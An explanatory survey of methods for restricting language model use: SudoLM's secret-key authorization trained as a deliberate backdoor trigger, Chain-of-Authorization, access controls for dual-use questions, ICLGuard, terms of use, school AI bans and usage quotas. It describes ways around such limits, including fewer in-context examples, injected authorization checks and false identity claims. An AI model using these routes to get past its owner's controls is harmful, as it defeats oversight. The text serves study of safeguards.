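*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) draws an older distinction between "structural" methods, such as licenses and access limits, and "technical" ones, such as RLHF and output filters. Structural methods need someone to monitor users, and they fail if the model's weights leak, as those of Meta's Llama did. Users can get around technical methods with clever prompts or further training. The paper discusses both kinds of method as ways to prevent harm, so the distinction is about how a limit works rather than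 the reason for it.

### Unlocking knowledge for authorized users

A model that refuses to discuss prescription drugs turns away doctors as well as teenagers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, call this "one-size-fits-all" alignment. Their alternative, authorization alignment, uses DPO to teach one model two behaviors and a secret key to switch between them. The training has four steps:

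1. **Choose what to lock.** In the main experiment, this was all medical knowledge. The team used about 7,320 patients' questions and doctors' answers from an online forum and kept a fifth for testing.
2. **Create a key.** The key is a meaningless string of ten random tokens, which goes into the system prompt of an authorized user.
3. **Build preference pairs.** Whether the model should answer a medical question depends on the key.
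4. **Train with the DPO loss.** The key, if there is one, counts as part of the prompt.

| Prompt | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question with the key | Detailed answer | Refusal |
| Medical question without the key | Refusal | Detailed answer |
| Other question without the key | Helpful answer | Refusal |

The two kinds of medical pair contain the same answers in opposite order. If the model ignored the key, the gap between the implicit rewards of the detailed answer and the refusal would be the same number, g, in both. The average loss would then be:

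½ × ( −log σ(g) − log σ(−g) )

This loss is lowest when g is 0, where it equals 0.693, the same as before training. A model that uses the key can reduce the loss to 0.05 by reaching a gap of 3 in favor of the detailed answer with the key and 3 in favor of the refusal without it. The model therefore has to rely on the key to reduce the loss much on these pairs. The pairs with other questions teach the model to keep answering ordinary requests when there is no key.

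Security researchers call such a hidden trigger a backdoor and usually treat it as an attack, but here the owner installs it on purpose.

The team tested the method on two sizes of Llama 2 and on Llama 3 8B. All three models correctly decided whether to answer in at least 99.7% of the medical tests. A model that always answered, or one that refused every medical question, would have scored 60%. With the key, Llama 3's medical answers were as good as those of a model with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data (92.5 against 91.8, as scored by GPT-4). Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 65.2 to 63.9.

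A second experiment locked facts about 20 of 200 invented authors, much as a company might lock confidential but harmless records. The models made the right decision 95% to 98% of the time, a modest improvement on the 91% that a model would have scored by always answering.

Nobody is likely to guess the key. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token keys, and the models refused every time the team tried a wrong one. A leak is a more realistic danger. SudoLM has a single fixed key, so anyone who obtained it could unlock everything, and the owner would have to retrain the model to change it.

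### Many users with different permissions

A hospital might let one employee see cardiology records and another see payroll, but a single key can't give them different permissions. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a label for each user's permissions in the system prompt. Before answering, the model writes out which permission the request needs, which one the user has, and whether they match.

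This method uses supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. The training examples include users with the right permission, the wrong one, or none, and the model learns to imitate both the written check and the answer or refusal that follows.

Three models trained with Chain-of-Authorization, ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, refused nearly all unauthorized requests. On questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, users with the wrong permission got through at most 0.14% of the time, compared with 79% to 100% for SudoLM. The comparison puts SudoLM at a disadvantage because it has only two levels of access and was not designed to tell one valid permission from another. Chain-of-Authorization also reduced accuracy for authorized users. Mistral 7B answered 57.0% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 67.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

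The written check seems to control the answer. When the researchers inserted a false mismatch into it, the model went from never refusing authorized users to always refusing them. The experiment did not test inserting a false approval, which is what an attacker would want to do.

Neither system can establish who a user is. Other software has to check the person's credentials and supply the key or label.

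### When identity matters for safety

Both a vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous might ask, "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) places such questions in a "grey zone", where the harm depends on who asks and why. Safety training can't settle these cases reliably, because the model has to judge from what the user typed, and anyone can claim to work in a laboratory.

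Wybitul proposes to refuse grey-zone requests by default and let verified users unlock them. In one illustration, basic biology is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An identity check would cost less than $2 per user. Even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries.

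This limit depends on the user but is meant to prevent harm, so it falls between safety steering and a pure use restriction. It is only a proposal and has not been tested in an experiment. Linking people's names to their questions would make surveillance easier, and researchers in countries without the required certificates could lose access.

### Protecting the owner's interests

A model's owner may want to stop people from using it for a particular task. Users can teach a language model a new task through in-context learning, which means putting examples in the prompt, such as 16 labeled news sentences followed by one for the model to label. *ICLGuard* (Si, Backes and Zhang, 2024) lets the owner disable in-context learning for chosen data. In the paper's hypothetical example, an owner has to stop users from classifying the sentiment of a political group's tweets.

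They distinguish this from reducing toxicity, which they trace mostly to biased training data. They also separate "model usage authorization", which controls who may use a model, from "applicability authorization", which controls what data it will work on. ICLGuard does the latter by training a small set of added weights with three losses:

- The disable loss pushes the probabilities of the possible labels toward zero on the locked data.
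- The maintenance loss keeps the model's labels the same on other data.
- The utility loss keeps its internal states on ordinary text close to those of the original model.

In one test, the team locked the task of sorting questions into six categories. The accuracy of a Llama model with 13 billion parameters fell from 70% to 13%, roughly the level of guessing, while its accuracy on three other tasks fell by at most 4 percentage points. Locking the classification of financial news also lowered accuracy on movie reviews by 13 percentage points, probably because the two tasks share labels such as "positive" and "negative". Users could partly get around this lock by giving the model 4 examples instead of 16, which raised accuracy on financial news from 31% to 52%.

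This method makes the model give bad labels without explanation instead of refusing, so someone whose permitted task resembles the locked one might never find out why the results were poor.

Most owners rely on contracts to set these limits. When Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers in April 2024, 16 banned customers from using a model to build a competing service, and another 6 banned training other models on the model's output. Such rules are hard to build into a model, because a competitor collecting training data may send the same requests as a teacher writing practice questions.

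Terms of use can also restrict where someone uses an answer. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. OpenAI did not let customers infer people's emotions in workplaces or schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A customer might therefore be allowed to use a model to label a character in a novel "frustrated", but not an employee. Age limits differed too, with a minimum of 13 at OpenAI and 18 at Anthropic, whatever the local law.

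Some of these rules hinder legitimate research. Psychologists sometimes deceive participants in experiments, and social scientists often analyze emotions in text, but the terms leave it unclear whether researchers may use certain models for these purposes. Davidson and colleagues suggest a standard addendum that would permit research with ethical oversight.

Enforcement of the terms of use is weak, especially for open models that people run on their own computers. Companies have a legal reason to obey the terms, but individuals rarely read them. To enforce them strictly, a provider would have to monitor its users' conversations closely.

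### Protecting learning

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted AI because of how it might affect students, regardless of the quality of its answers. New York City introduced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students through eighth grade. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own", according to a transcript from the New York City Mayor's Office (2026). New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* warns that AI makes it easier for students to skip the thinking they need to do themselves. A better chatbot could make this worse, since students would have less reason to correct its work.

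The New York rule sets different limits for different users. Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that teachers may still use approved tools to plan lessons and translate materials. High school students get limited access, and the moratorium exempts assistive technology in disabled students' education plans.

The Los Angeles and New York school districts are restricting AI use without changing a model. In Los Angeles, software blocks all generative AI tools on student laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). New York is disabling AI features in 38 programs, but it had not said which ones when Chalkbeat published *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026), and officials admitted they had little data on how much AI schools were using. These blocks don't apply to family computers at home.

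The bans may not last. Both districts also blocked ChatGPT soon after its release in 2022 and softened their positions within months, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Mayor Mamdani based his case partly on having seen no study showing that AI benefits students in these grades, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. That lack of evidence is a reason for caution with young children, but it doesn't show that the tools harm them.

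### Dependence and loss of skill

Adults might also lose skills by handing too much work to a chatbot, or find it hard to stop using one. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI developers and researchers have neglected both risks. They found only 10 papers on cognitive and mental health threats among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025.

One stated reason is that harmful text is more "tangible" than dependence on a model. A classifier can flag an insult, but dependence builds up over many conversations in which every answer may be harmless, so a single preference pair can't easily capture it.

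The evidence of harm is suggestive, and AI addiction is not yet a formal diagnosis. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a study in which people who wrote essays with AI had more trouble recalling parts of them than people who used a search engine or no tool. In another study, of nearly 1,000 consultants, those with AI did better at data science tasks but worse at answering technical questions about the skills involved. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that most studies in this area rely on people's own reports at a single point in time, which makes it hard to show that AI caused the problem.

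Some researchers propose two ways to make people use chatbots less. Under a soft limit, providers would train the model to detect excessive use and suggest a break. Under a hard limit, they would shut the service off after a set amount of time. The researchers think hard limits are probably necessary because addicted users tend to ignore advice, as smokers ignore warnings on cigarette packets. Providers already cut off free users who reach a quota, but for financial reasons.

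A quota is easy to enforce, but it would stop a novelist in the middle of a chapter as readily as someone avoiding their friends. It also needs evidence from trials, which Chalkidis and Søgaard don't provide. Their other suggestion, that developers could reward a model for making users think, fits preference training better. For example, the model could ask what ingredients users have before proposing a recipe.

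### When preference training can enforce a limit

If a teacher and a student send the same request and the rest of the prompt is also identical, the model gives each possible answer the same probability for both.

Suppose a developer wants the model to write essays for teachers and refuse students. The prompts don't identify the user, and 70% of the preference pairs come from teachers. The DPO loss on these pairs is lowest when the implicit reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favor of writing the essay. The model would learn the same preference for both groups, and collecting more pairs in the same proportions would not change it.

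Preference training can limit who uses a model and for what if something trustworthy in the prompt identifies the user or purpose, as SudoLM's key does. It also suits limits on the form of an answer, such as giving hints instead of solutions. It is a poor way to enforce rules about what people do with an answer later or how many hours they have spent chatting.

Training also makes unwanted answers rare but not impossible, which might be tolerable when the answer is a mild insult but not when it reveals medical records. A company with confidential data would do better to keep it out of the model and use ordinary access controls to limit which files each user can retrieve.

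### One request under different rules

Suppose a 13-year-old asks for a 600-word essay on the causes of the First World War. The essay is harmless, but the result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety training | The model writes the essay. |
| SudoLM, with essay writing locked | The model refuses unless the account supplies the key. |
| Chain-of-Authorization | The model compares the student's label with the permission required, and refuses if they don't match. |
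| ICLGuard | The model writes the essay, because the lock affects only chosen labeling tasks. |
| Provider's terms | The model writes the essay, but the student may be breaking a rule on age or plagiarism. |
| School ban | Software blocks the chatbot on a school laptop, but not on a computer at home. |
| Time quota | The model writes the essay if the student has time left. |
| Reward for critical thinking | The model asks for the student's own argument and comments on it. |

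Typing "I'm a teacher" would not get the student past SudoLM or the block on the laptop, because neither depends on who the student claims to be. The same lie could easily fool a model trained to work out from the conversation alone who should get an essay.
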